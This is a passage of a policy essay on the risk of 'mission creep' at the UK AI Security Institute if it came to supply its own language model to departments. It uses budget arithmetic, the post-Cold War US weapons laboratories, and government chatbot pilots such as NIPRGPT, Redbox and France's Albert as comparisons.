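The two units also share people. Oliver Ilott, a founding director of AISI, leads the Taskforce, as Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported in August. Jade Leung was AISI's chief technology officer until September and is now both its vice-chair and security adviser to the Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). If the Taskforce needed a model quickly, Ilott would know what AISI's engineers could do and whom to contact.

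This is easy to overstate, because Ilott was responsible for both subjects before the reorganisation. From August 2025 he was the interim director general at DSIT responsible for "AI opportunities" and for AISI, according to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. A later biography, London Tech Week's *Ollie Ilot*, lists AI adoption and oversight of AISI among his duties. AISI didn't start supplying models to departments during the year or so that he supervised both, but that is weak evidence of restraint because it had no usable model to supply. His history could make him more willing to turn AISI into a software supplier or, because he helped to found a safety institute, unusually reluctant to do so.

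Since the move, ministers have asked AISI for more of its existing work. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister gave AISI a significant role in shaping technical standards (Narayan, 2026). He began with the factory inspectorate of 1833, which had four inspectors for thousands of mills. Because the inspectors did not run mills themselves, the comparison helps anyone at AISI who wants to stay out of services.

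On 30 November Burnham went further and had AISI publish its warning to him about AI systems that could soon improve themselves without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards, and offered its help with evaluation to AI companies and other governments. This is a real expansion of AISI's work, but Burnham announced it openly and the added work is testing. He also created a Cabinet committee, which he chairs, to pursue AI's opportunities and manage its risks. A proposal to use an AISI model across Whitehall could go to that committee, which would at least create a record of who proposed it and when.

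### Who else might build a national model

The Turing Institute has asked most directly for the job. Lord Tarassenko told the Lords that a British model led by the Turing would cost "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". It would draw on expertise from universities and British companies and on data from bodies such as the BBC and the Met Office. The minister promised to look into the idea and write back. In October the Turing's chief executive, George Williamson, repeated that Britain needed its own AI that nobody abroad could cut off (Stan, 2026, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*).

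The lower price, £10 million, would pay for roughly five million hours on H100 chips at an assumed £2 an hour. That is enough for 250 training runs like those of Tice and colleagues. If a team spent all those hours on one model at the same efficiency, it would use about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the amount at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Staff, data and failed attempts would cost extra.

A model of that size would probably lag well behind the best American ones but still be able to summarise a case file. The Turing's argument that this is affordable applies equally to AISI, whose annual budget is several times £10 million. A safety lab could therefore produce a useful national model as a by-product of research, without anyone having approved a sovereign AI programme.

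*The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026), from the Tony Blair Institute think tank, argues that a national rival to ChatGPT would be a mistake because Britain cannot match American and Chinese spending. It recommends adapting open models, which anyone can download, and proposes an Open-Source AI Lab to do this. The lab would fine-tune the models for government and for fields such as health, and build safety layers and testing tools for departments to share. It would grow out of the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a government team that makes AI tools for the public sector, and AISI would be one of its outside partners.

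This proposal dates from March, before the cut-off, but it partly addresses the problem the cut-off exposed. Once a government has downloaded an open model and has enough chips to run it, a foreign government cannot easily take it away. For this reason, Coleman and Lawrence recommend open models as a fallback, along with enough computing capacity under British control to run critical services. Open models are also not much worse than closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

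Both models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are Chinese. Lord Tarassenko told the Lords that Britain should not rely on Chinese open models "for obvious reasons", and a good part of the case for training a British model depends on whether he is right. If officials are content to run an adapted Chinese model on isolated machines, they already have a sovereign fallback, at least in the sense that nobody can switch it off. They need a model from another source if they fear that the Chinese developers have hidden something in theirs. AISI's researchers would be obvious people to ask whether that fear is justified, and answering would be ordinary safety work.

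The third route is a private company. Cosine, a British start-up, announced in June that it would build a frontier model called Lumen Sovereign on Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol. BT, HSBC and the defence company BAE Systems were among the firms that signed up, according to Constantin (2026), in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*. The government's sovereign AI fund has invested in Cosine and in another AI company, Ineffable Intelligence. Of the three routes, ministers had publicly committed money only to this one by the time of the Lords debate.

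### Does the money elsewhere protect AISI?

The government's spending suggests that AISI will not soon have to provide a British model, despite the cut-off, the calls for such a model and the new office. The whole £1.6 billion that the minister described was for companies and hardware. One of the fund's five priorities, trust, integrity and assurance in AI, is close to AISI's own field, but even there the plan is to support businesses.

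AISI probably faces less pressure to build or deploy a model itself, because a minister who wants a British model can call Cosine and an official who wants a secure chatbot can call i.AI. Both organisations also have a reason to object if AISI moves into their work. Downs expected public bodies to defend their territories, which helps a safety lab that wants to stay out of other organisations' work.

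AISI may also face less pressure to supply a model if ministers keep defining sovereignty as leverage, because it would then be more useful to them as an examiner. Coleman and Lawrence call AISI's safety expertise Britain's main strategic leverage. They want AISI to work on verification, the technical methods for checking whether countries are obeying a future agreement to slow AI development. American companies and other governments may value this help, but few of them would need a British AI assistant for office work.

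But the protection depends on the alternatives succeeding. Cosine is a young company, and it could run out of money, produce a poor model or accept a foreign buyer. The Turing may not get its funding. Either failure would leave the demand for a sovereign model unmet and give ministers one fewer organisation to turn to. If the alternatives succeed, AISI might instead have to judge the safety of a model in which its own sponsor had invested.

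The position would change most if AISI held the only capable British model. In that scenario, AISI has trained a model for research, about as good as the commercial systems of a year earlier, and Cosine's project has failed. On a Friday, Washington withdraws the American models again. Departments lose the assistants they use for ordinary work, and the Taskforce, which encouraged them to adopt those assistants, has to find a replacement by Monday. Nobody trusts the Chinese models, and AISI already has a working British model running on its machines.

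Even if AISI's leaders were as reluctant to run a service as Wilson and Dunleavy would expect, their reluctance would make little difference that weekend. A lab head can tell a department that wants a cheaper chatbot to go elsewhere, but would find it much harder to refuse the prime minister's office in an emergency, and refusing might well be wrong. A minister who ordered the lab to help would also be making an open decision, so providing the first few thousand accounts would not be mission creep.

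Mission creep could begin after the emergency. Once the American models return, most officials go back to them because they are better than AISI's. But somebody writes a plan for the next emergency that names AISI's model as the fallback. If the next warning is as short as 90 minutes, AISI has to keep chips free, fix security holes and test every update. A few hundred officials should probably use the model each week, so that switching to it doesn't fail in an emergency. AISI would then be running a standing service, which is the fourth stage of use, but with so few users that someone counting accounts would not notice.

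The researchers could still experiment on a copy, because a model is a set of files. But the time engineers spent looking after the fallback, and the chips reserved for it, would be unavailable for experiments. Ministers could solve this by sending the files to i.AI or another digital team, which would let AISI return to its research. In the first weeks only AISI's engineers would know how to run the model well, so it would be best to arrange the transfer before anyone needed the model.

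## Does a safety lab need users to defend its budget?

An emergency could bring a lab's model into general use over a weekend, and budget reviews could do the same more slowly. Every few years, a finance ministry asks each public body what its money has bought. A safety lab finds this hard to answer because its best results are harms that did not happen, while a lab that runs a service can count its users. If finance ministries accepted only that kind of answer, even a lab whose leaders disliked running services would eventually want to run one.

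### Harms that did not happen

Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab's work halves the yearly chance of a £10 billion AI accident, from 2% to 1%. That work would be worth £100 million a year on average, which is more than AISI was due to receive in any year of its 2025 plans. The chance of going ten years without such an accident would be 90% with the lab and 82% without it. If no accident happened in that time, neither a Treasury official nor the lab could tell whether the lab had made any difference.

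AISI's founding mission is hard to defend in a budget. In 2023 the UK government told it to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. AISI could try to measure surprise, for example by recording its predictions about new models and scoring them a year later, but no department has an established way to assign a monetary value to reducing it.

AISI's sponsor has instead counted activity. In its annual report for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) credited AISI with testing more than 30 advanced models, publishing its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, securing access agreements with the main developers and enlarging its technical staff. AISI's own early reporting was similar. Its *Fourth progress report*, from 2024, listed a technical blog post, an office in San Francisco, a partnership with Canada and a team of more than 30 researchers. Headcount measures cost,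 and it would be the same if the researchers had found nothing.

The department placed AISI under an outcome called "technology you can trust". The only key indicator for that outcome is the share of British adults who say they came across potentially harmful content or behaviour online in the past four weeks. That share was 66% in the summer of 2025, down from 68% a year earlier. It would not change much if AISI doubled its work or stopped altogether. None of the ten principal risks on the department's register at the end of March mentioned dangerous AI systems.

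Other parts of the same department had much better figures for use and savings. GOV.UK One Login, which lets people sign in to public services, had about twelve million accounts, and the GOV.UK app had over 300,000 downloads. Consult, an AI tool that sorts replies to public consultations, had saved £200,000 and 2,418 staff hours across three consultations. The money saved was small, about a third of 1% of AISI's budget for the year, but the figure is easy to understand and an auditor can check it.

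Ministers have one figure for AISI that comes closer to measuring results, which is the number of vulnerabilities its testers have found in companies' models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended AISI's work partly by citing this large number in a written answer of March 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence: National Security*, on the website Parallel Parliament). It is better evidence than a headcount because each vulnerability is a specific fault that somebody can fix. But a rising count may mean that the testers have improved or that the models have become worse, and one serious flaw can matter more than many trivial ones.

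A safety lab can produce countable results without users. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) credits two government pilots of frontier AI with helping to find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems, a count that did not depend on anyone signing up for a chatbot. Such results will be easier to produce in cyber security, where a repair leaves a record, than in research on whether a future system might deceive its operators.

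### What AISI has received

DSIT (2025) allocated AISI £66 million for the financial year 2025/26. The Treasury's June 2025 spending review, which set departments' budgets for several years, added £240 million for the four years to March 2030. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, this money for studying AI's dangers came out of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for economic growth and wider use of AI.

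DSIT (2025) divided AISI's £240 million into £60 million a year, 9% less than the year before, and described it as funding "to maintain current operations". At 2% inflation, a flat £60 million loses about 6% of its buying power by the fourth year. AISI was the smallest item in the department's table. ARIA, an agency that funds high-risk research, was due to rise from £184 million to £400 million over the same period.

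The department also kept the right to cut funding for work that was "not delivering the outcomes expected" and increase it for work that was. The rule is sensible, but it favours bodies that can demonstrate their outcomes. A lab with a flat budget and online harm as its main indicator would have good reason to look for an outcome that was easier to demonstrate.

A year later, on 24 October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI but did not say which years it covered. If ministers spread it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, AISI would have £100 million a year, two-thirds more than planned.

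At the end of November the Prime Minister's Office put the Budget's new money at £500 million, but that total covers frontier testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. If the £120 million is part of that total, AISI's share is just under a quarter.

### The licence calculation

Suppose a safety lab has spent £100 million training a model, and a Treasury official notices that the government pays £15 a month for each of 500,000 civil servants to use a commercial AI assistant. All the figures in this example are assumptions. The licences cost £90 million a year, so replacing them with the lab's model would repay the cost of training in just over 13 months. The official could even ignore the £100 million, since the government cannot get it back. The first year's saving would then be the full £90 million, one and a half times AISI's planned annual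 budget of £60 million, and a lab that had trouble showing any value would seem to pay for itself.

Running the service would cost about £45 million a year, though, which halves the saving. At £2 an hour for each H100, £20 million would pay for about 1,140 chips answering requests day and night, or one for every 440 accounts. A support staff of 150 at £100,000 each, including overheads, adds £15 million. The remaining £10 million is for security, and is probably modest for a system that holds the documents of half a million officials.

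The model will also fall further behind commercial systems over time. If it was a year behind the best of them when the service opened, and the lab didn't update it, it would be about three years behind two years later. The lab could train successors for £100 million each, and the saving would then depend mostly on how often it did so. The last column below shows how much time each civil servant could lose per working day to a weaker model before the saving disappeared, assuming that staff time costs £30 an hour and there are 220 working days in a year.

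| New model every | Retraining, per year | Saving left, per year | Time loss that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never, or research budget pays | £0 | £45 million | 49 seconds a day |
| Four years | £25 million | £20 million | 22 seconds a day |
| Three years | £33 million | £12 million | 13 seconds a day |
| Two years | £50 million | −£5 million | Already gone |

At these costs, the saving disappears if the lab retrains more often than about every 27 months, even if the model is as good as the commercial one. If the model is worse, losing 22 seconds per official per day is enough to erase the saving, and rewriting one clumsy summary would easily take longer than that. Even if the lab could run and renew the model for nothing, a loss of 98 seconds a day would wipe out the entire £90 million.

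When the lab trains a large model because of the service, part of the training cost belongs to the service, however the lab records it. The best argument for the saving is that the lab would train new models for its research anyway, so the service should not have to pay for them. This holds if the researchers and the civil servants want the same model at the same time. But experiments often need several small models, or a deliberately flawed one, while the service needs a single large, dependable one.

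The lost seconds are also easier to dismiss than the licence fees. Cancelling a licence leaves cash in a department's budget, but saving half a minute of an official's day does not, and a finance ministry that has heard many software suppliers promise to save time may reasonably ignore such claims. So the lab can win a budget argument with this calculation even when its service makes the government as a whole worse off.

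Fixed costs also give the lab a reason to seek more users. If it retrains the model every four years, security and retraining cost £35 million a year however many people use the service. Each account saves £180 a year in licence fees and costs £70 in chips and support, which leaves £110 toward those fixed costs. The service therefore needs about 318,000 accounts to break even. A pilot with 20,000 would lose almost £33 million a year, and its managers could truthfully tell the Treasury that adding users would reduce the loss. Niskanen's budget-maximising official would readily make that argument, but managers with no interest in a larger budget might make it too.

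The supplier could also cut its price to keep the contract. At £11 a month, the licences would cost £66 million, less than the £70 million the lab's service costs with retraining every four years. The government might therefore save more by threatening to use its own model than by using it. AI companies sometimes give governments large discounts. The Treasury's October package, for example, included up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new biosecurity lab.

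The calculation is more favourable where no commercial licence is available, as with some secret files. But the benefit there is security, and there would probably be far fewer than 318,000 users.

### Weapons laboratories after the Cold War

The American nuclear weapons laboratories faced a similar problem on a much larger scale. The Energy Department owns Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, and contractors run them. Their purpose was deterrence, which, like safety research, succeeds when a disaster doesn't happen. Then the Soviet Union collapsed, and in September 1992 the United States carried out its last nuclear test. The laboratories still had thousands of scientists, some of the world's fastest computers and loyal supporters in Congress, but the government no longer wanted new warheads.

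The laboratories turned to industry, using a 1989 law that let contractor-run laboratories sign cooperative research and development agreements with companies. The laboratory contributes staff, equipment or know-how but no cash, and the company contributes staff, materials or money. By the mid-1990s the department's laboratories had signed more than a thousand of these agreements, on subjects from car engines and computer chips to textiles. The laboratories could now point to customers, although rules against competing with private firms limited what they could sell.

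In 1995 a task force led by Robert Galvin of Motorola criticised this search for a new purpose. Its report, *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories*, argued that industrial competitiveness should not become a main mission because most companies did not need what the laboratories were good at. The task force wanted the laboratories to concentrate on national security, energy, the environment and the basic science behind these, and it welcomed cooperation with industry that grew out of this work. It also blamed the department and Congress for supervising the laboratories in too much detail, so it did not attribute all the trouble to laboratory managers looking for money.

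Congress soon cut the funds reserved for industrial agreements, and the number of agreements fell. The laboratories survived mainly because their old sponsor still needed them. When President Clinton decided in 1995 to seek a complete ban on nuclear tests, somebody had to make sure, without test explosions, that ageing warheads would still work. This job, called stockpile stewardship, brought the laboratories billions of dollars a year for supercomputers, lasers and experiments. Their directors also began to report each year on the condition of the weapons, which presidents wanted to know regardless of how many users the laboratories had.

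This history supports part of the worry about a safety lab. Capable people with expensive machines did go looking for customers when their original work seemed less urgent. But the customers were a weak defence, since Congress could cut the programme within a few years. The core mission was a much stronger defence. The parallel is limited because each weapons laboratory employed thousands of people and had members of Congress who would fight for local jobs, whereas AISI has a couple of hundred staff and no town depends on it for work.

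A laboratory's search for new work sometimes goes well. The Energy Department helped start the Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA. Charles DeLisi, who ran the department's health and environmental research, began promoting the idea in 1986. The geneticist David Botstein mocked it as a scheme for unemployed bomb-makers, and Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, home to two of the weapons laboratories, was glad to find them something new. But the project used skills the laboratories already had. The department had studied genetic damage from radiation for decades, and Los Alamos housed a DNA database. The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, was better suited to the project, and it joined, became the larger funder and took over much of the work.

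DeLisi proposed the genome project before the Cold War ended, so the loss of the laboratories' old purpose cannot fully explain his proposal. The project helped the laboratories and was also worth doing, which shows that outsiders cannot judge a new project only by whether it helps a laboratory's budget.

Livermore's plan for a fusion power plant is a closer parallel to an AI lab with a research model. The National Ignition Facility, which Livermore completed in 2009, uses 192 laser beams to crush a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel. Its main purpose was stockpile stewardship, because the crushed fuel briefly reproduces some conditions inside a nuclear explosion. From about 2008, Livermore also promoted a plan called Laser Inertial Fusion Energy, or LIFE, to generate electricity in the same way. An early version surrounded the fusion chamber with uranium or spent nuclear fuel to produce more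 energy, and a later one relied on fusion alone. Livermore consulted electricity companies and talked of a working plant in the 2020s.

The research laser was far from a working power plant. It could fire at most a few times a day, while a plant would have had to fire about 16 times a second. At that rate, a plant would have used roughly 1.4 million fuel targets a day, each costing well under a dollar, while the research targets cost thousands. The laser also missed its 2012 deadline for ignition, the point at which the fuel releases more energy than the laser delivers to it, and Livermore then gave up LIFE. The laser reached ignition in December 2022, when it delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, but it drew about 300 megajoules from the grid to do so.

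Livermore's LIFE program never had a customer, so the lab's attempt to expand through it failed. Livermore could not physically have supplied electricity before its research succeeded, but a lab could give officials a language model the week after training it, long before researchers understood how the model behaved.

The laboratories' newest mission does involve AI. President Trump's order of 24 November 2025, which launched the Genesis Mission, directs the Energy Department to combine its laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and experimental equipment in one platform. It is to include foundation models for particular sciences, AI agents that can test hypotheses and automate research, and links to robotic laboratories. The order calls for a first demonstration on at least one scientific problem within 270 days.

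The intended users are scientists at the laboratories and other agencies, along with approved partners in universities and companies. Officials also have to settle who will own and license the results. This is a standing state-built AI service, partly for firms, but it isn't mission creep, because a president ordered it openly. The laboratories also aren't safety labs, although some of their staff have helped to test commercial models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. A safety lab with its own chips and a trained model might attract a similar order. But the Energy Department's laboratories had a long tradition of sharing large machines with outside researchers, which AISI lacks.

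### When alarm pays the bill

AISI's 2026 budget increase is the best evidence that a safety lab can grow without users. In October 2025 its sponsor planned to hold its budget steady for four years. Twelve months later the Treasury gave it £120 million more, although it still had no model in service. The stated reasons were testing new systems, doing research and developing technical standards, all of which AISI already did.

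Fear is a plausible explanation for the change. The Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the money to growing concern after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. Burnham suspected that AI tools had also helped to carry out a cyber attack on Britain's benefits department. That attack cannot have been the cause, because a month after the Budget he described it as recent, but it may well influence the next Budget.

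But fear was probably only part of the reason. A new prime minister and chancellor were putting money into AI generally, including chip design and British AI companies, and AISI may have benefited from that. The Treasury also said the security measures would help businesses and public services adopt AI. The case for funding AISI therefore still includes AI adoption, though it doesn't require AISI to supply the AI.

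Alarm also does not always increase a safety lab's funding. The same incidents worried Americans, and the companies involved were American, yet CAISI had only $10 million a year. An alarmed government may prefer to spend on reducing the danger directly. Alongside AISI's money, the Treasury announced £70 million for a separate centre that will use AI tools to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. AISI may have to compete with that centre in a later spending review, and the centre will be able to count the weaknesses it has found.

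AISI also depends on others for its most useful number, the count of models tested. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and AISI regained access after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should also prove its worth in other ways, since it has no legal power to demand models and faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. They warn it against "spearheading public sector deployment of AI", which they say would overstretch its technical staff.

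Their alternative would give AISI a different kind of user. Several other national safety institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free software for testing models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to become the standard tool for companies that check AI systems for paying clients. AISI would also help set requirements for those companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that this would take AISI beyond its present mandate and would need a conscious political decision.

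People who rely on Inspect could become a user constituency, a group that depends on a service and will lobby to keep it. They would create some of the same work as chatbot users, such as bug reports and complaints when an update breaks something. But Inspect users would be much safer supporters for a lab that needs them, because they would want AISI to remain good at testing, whereas civil servants with a chatbot would mainly want AISI to keep the chatbot running.

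An annual report to the prime minister might also help. The weapons laboratories' annual assessments gave presidents a reason to keep paying for expertise they hoped never to use. AISI's November letter to Burnham served a similar purpose once, during a crisis. A yearly report with dated predictions that outsiders could score would give the Treasury evidence of AISI's judgement even in years when nothing went wrong.

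The temptation to take on users would be strongest in those years. AISI's four-year plan ends in March 2030, and somebody will have to argue for the next one. If the preceding two years have been calm, the fears of 2026 may seem exaggerated, even if AISI's work helped to keep them calm. A lab with a trained model could then offer to save the Treasury £90 million a year by replacing licensed products, and what offsets that saving would mostly be later spending or staff time in other departments.

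## What happens when civil servants want to use an experimental model?

A lab that made the Treasury such an offer would probably find officials who wanted to use its model. Since 2024 the American, British and French governments have given staff experimental AI assistants for office work. None of the teams that built these assistants had trained the underlying model, so these cases are better evidence about users than about a lab with its own model.

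### A laboratory's chatbot with 700,000 users

The US Air Force Research Laboratory released a chatbot called NIPRGPT in June 2024, named after NIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for unclassified work. In its launch announcement, the laboratory called the chatbot an "experimental bridge" that staff could use while commercial products went through the military's security checks. Air Force and Space Force members, their civilian colleagues and contractors could register at no cost to themselves or their units. The laboratory planned to measure computing efficiency and security compliance, and to use people's comments in later talks with suppliers.

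NIPRGPT therefore started at the third stage of use, as a pilot outside the research team. This wasn't mission creep, because the Air Force's chief information officer launched it with the laboratory and said so publicly. Leaders wanted troops to have an approved tool before they pasted sensitive material into unapproved ones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*.

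More than 80,000 people tried the chatbot in its first three months, or about 27,000 a month. By December 2025 the total was 700,000, an average of about 41,000 new people a month after the first three months. Some of the later growth came from the other armed services, whose staff could also use it. Both totals include anyone who tried the chatbot once, so they don't show how many people relied on it.

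The laboratory kept saying that the chatbot was temporary. DefenseScoop's *How things are going with the Air Force's experimental NIPRGPT chatbot* reports that five months after the launch, the laboratory's AI lead, Amanda Bullock, called it "at its heart, a research experiment" and said she did not expect it to be the lasting tool. People were using it to summarise documents, write drafts and get help with code. As they grew keener, they asked for better features, and some wanted their own copy of the system. Bullock's team told them that what they needed already existed as a commercial product. She also said the laboratory was short of computing power.

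Wilson and Dunleavy would expect a research body to behave this way. But Bullock's reluctance did little to reduce demand, since most of the 700,000 arrived after she said the chatbot would not last.

Resistance also came from outside the Air Force. In April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT on its own networks over concerns about cyber security and data handling. Some AI companies complained that the Air Force was wasting time and money building a system it could buy. The companies clearly stood to gain from a sale, but they had a point, because NIPRGPT ran on their industry's models. The Air Force never disclosed which ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine says they reportedly included customised versions of Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and an Air Force spokesperson described the system as commercial tools that industry had integrated with the laboratory's help.

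On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI to its whole workforce, starting with Gemini. The Air Force had planned to close NIPRGPT in 2026 but then moved the closure up to 31 December, when the current contract ended, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*. Users had three weeks to move. They would lose their chat histories and workspaces and had to save any important files themselves, without an export tool. Officials admitted in the closure memo that GenAI.mil might not meet every need.

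So a sponsor can quickly close an experimental service that hundreds of thousands of people have used, if the sponsor has a replacement and accepts some inconvenience. NIPRGPT had as many users as a standing service, the fourth stage, but officials kept treating it as a pilot, which probably made it easier to close.

### Redbox and the copy that outlived it

The Incubator for AI (i.AI) developed Britain's Redbox. According to DSIT's public record, officials previously had no language model approved for documents marked "official sensitive", and the Cabinet Office had banned ChatGPT. Redbox let officials upload such documents and choose between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. i.AI added as little as possible of its own, and wanted to provide access to models rather than evaluate or improve them. Redbox was never a research subject, so it also began at the third stage.

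In February 2025 about 2,000 people used Redbox in the Cabinet Office, the science department and the prime minister's office, and roughly 150 more joined each week. They used it on 7,000 documents that month. The support work was growing too. i.AI usually released a new version more than once a week, took fault reports by email and in a chat group, and was preparing a training programme. It was still discussing how to manage the service in the long run, although people were already using it.

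The public record doesn't include Redbox's running cost. i.AI held one large account with the model companies, and users didn't have to pay for licences. Downs's law about free services suggests that the growth in users was only modest evidence of how much departments valued Redbox.

i.AI also published the code, which helped Redbox to spread. The Department for Business and Trade had its own copy running within a month in 2024, with the help of joint workshops and a staff secondment. Its senior leaders wanted to try the tool partly because the code was already mature, as the Department for Business and Trade's *DBT* explains. This department then added features of its own, including one that checks papers before they go to ministers and another that finds information about companies in internal databases.

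i.AI retired its Redbox code in December 2025, but the copy continued. Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026), in *From Redbox to DBT Assist*, explain that the department renamed its version because the two had grown so different, and that it was working on another tool, for trade negotiators. DBT Assist looks like a standing service within one department. i.AI could end its own work on Redbox, but it could not end the use of code it had given away. If a safety lab published its research model, another department could turn it into a service in the same way, without the lab's help or agreement. That would not be mission creep by the lab, although worried users might still phone the people who had trained the model.

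Ministers said that better products had overtaken Redbox. Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, told MPs in a letter that several of the pilots he had closed were "now superseded by more modern, widely available platforms" (Global Government Forum, *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul*, 2026). Microsoft's Copilot was probably the main rival. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told Parliament that 20,000 civil servants had tried it in late 2024, ten times as many as were using Redbox the following February. The tax authority later began an even larger Copilot rollout (Think Digital Partners, *HMRC launches largest government Copilot rollout*, 2025).

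### Albert, from chatbot to plumbing

France's state digital directorate, DINUM, built an assistant called Albert on open models trained by others (OECD, 2025). In 2024 the government said that Albert would become the standard conversational tool for all public staff. That had not happened by April 2026, according to *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations*, a report by three government inspectorates (Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues, 2026).

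The Albert name survives in Albert API, which lets software developers in ministries connect their programs to a selection of AI models. It started as a shared way to run models and has become a common base for AI across the French state, according to OECD's *Albert API* (2026). The government's video-meeting, document and spreadsheet programs all use it. An official may depend on Albert every day without ever opening a chatbot, and closing the API would break tools in several ministries.

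DINUM replaced the chatbot with a new product, the Assistant, which uses models from the French company Mistral. DINUM began a trial with 10,000 licences in December 2025. According to its *L'Assistant*, users sent over half a million messages and uploaded more than 150,000 documents in the first six months. That is only about two messages per user per week.

The official evaluation, DITP's *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026), drew on questionnaires, interviews and an exercise with 33 volunteers. Half of the questionnaire respondents used the Assistant at least once a week, and 75% found it useful for their job. In the exercise, volunteers took an average of 28 minutes to summarise a six-page document with the Assistant and 33 minutes without it, and independent markers gave slightly higher scores to the summaries written with it. The evaluators warn against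 generalising from such a small group. Managers and senior grades were also over-represented among the questionnaire respondents.

The government didn't wait long for the results. On 16 June 2026, the same month the evaluators sent out their last questionnaire, it opened the Assistant to about a million state employees, according to Boursorama's *Fonction publique* (2026). Ministers made this decision openly, and it moved the French chatbot from the third stage to the fourth, two years after they had first promised that step with Albert.

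France has published some costs, though not for Albert alone. DINUM committed €8.7 million to AI of all kinds between 2023 and 2025. Cunéo and colleagues put the Assistant's contract at about €300,000 a year, which pays for eight chips, enough for the equivalent of 10,000 active users. If only a tenth of staff are active at any time, that capacity covers nearly 100,000 people. Their estimate for a rollout to one or two million people is about €3 million a year. That is €3 or less per person, far below the £40 in chips per account assumed in the earlier licence calculation. But the estimate depends on light use. If 500,000 of a million employees were active users, the same cost per active user would bring the total to €15 million a year, excluding training and support.

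### How a pilot becomes a service

Each of these tools began with officials wanting to do things they could not do safely. In DITP's *Perception des agents publics sur l'arrivée de l'IA au travail* (2026), 89% of the French officials who responded used AI at work, and 55% used tools outside the formal rules. People who like AI may have been more likely to respond, but even a much lower figure would worry anyone responsible for confidential files. Cunéo and colleagues conclude that the state should give every official a secure general-purpose assistant.

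A safety lab might find that argument hard to resist because it is about safety. Officials are putting confidential documents into public chatbots, and the lab has a model that runs on government machines. Its managers could refuse a request for a more convenient chatbot as a distraction from research, but it would be more awkward to refuse a request to stop data leaks, especially if the lab had been warning ministers about such risks.

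Once people have an approved tool, they build habits around it. They save prompts that work, write instructions for colleagues and begin to expect new features. Depending on its design, the tool may also hold documents and conversations they want to keep. NIPRGPT kept chats and files, so its closure caused a scramble, whereas Redbox stored data for only 30 days. DINUM says Albert API keeps no record of conversations. Deleting data quickly makes a service easier to close, but it doesn't remove users' habits or the software other departments have connected to the service.

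Once civil servants rely on a model for their work, somebody has to fix faults, explain the tool to new staff and find more chips when it slows down. In France, the users' ministries have begun to share the cost. DINUM had €1.2 million for AI in 2026, less than it had asked for, and ministries were due to add about €1 million for shared infrastructure. A ministry that pays for part of a service can reasonably expect a say in how it runs, and would object if DINUM closed the service to free the chips for research.

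The tools reached different stages, and two of the six products below are offshoots that lasted longer than the chatbots they came from.

| Tool | Furthest stage of use | Last known position |
|---|---|---|
| NIPRGPT | Third: a pilot, but as large as a standing service | Closed December 2025 |
| Redbox | Third: a pilot in several departments | Retired December 2025 |
| DBT Assist | Fourth: a standing service in one department | In use, February 2026 |
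| Albert chatbot | Third: a pilot | General rollout never happened |
| Albert API | Fourth: a standing service for state developers | Active, July 2026 |
| The Assistant | Fourth: a standing service for officials | Open to about a million staff from June 2026 |

None of these tools went through the first two stages, because their builders had no research model to study. A safety lab would have more to lose by the third stage. NIPRGPT's builders could send users to Gemini without giving up anything they had made, but a lab's engineers might have spent two years on their model and be proud of it. They might also want to keep the records of real use for research. So the Air Force's easy closure of NIPRGPT is only moderate evidence that a lab would close its own pilot.

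### Commercial products as a brake

NIPRGPT and Redbox both ended when commercial products became good enough and had the necessary approval. Competition from such products strongly limits mission creep. A large AI company can spread the cost of a new model over millions of customers, while a state team has to keep up on a small budget. Companies also have salespeople, and companies complain when a government competes with them. If a lab's leaders don't want to run a service, they can point to the better product, as Bullock did.

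But a commercial product can only replace a state tool if officials are free to use it and can count on keeping access. GenAI.mil met both conditions because the Pentagon was buying from an American company. Britain replaced Redbox with products that were also largely American, and six months later the US government cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. Redbox depended on American models too, so it would not have been much of a fallback as it stood. But its users could switch between models, and i.AI could have connected it to an open model running on British machines. A government that wants to protect itself against a cut-off could therefore maintain an interface like Redbox without training a model.

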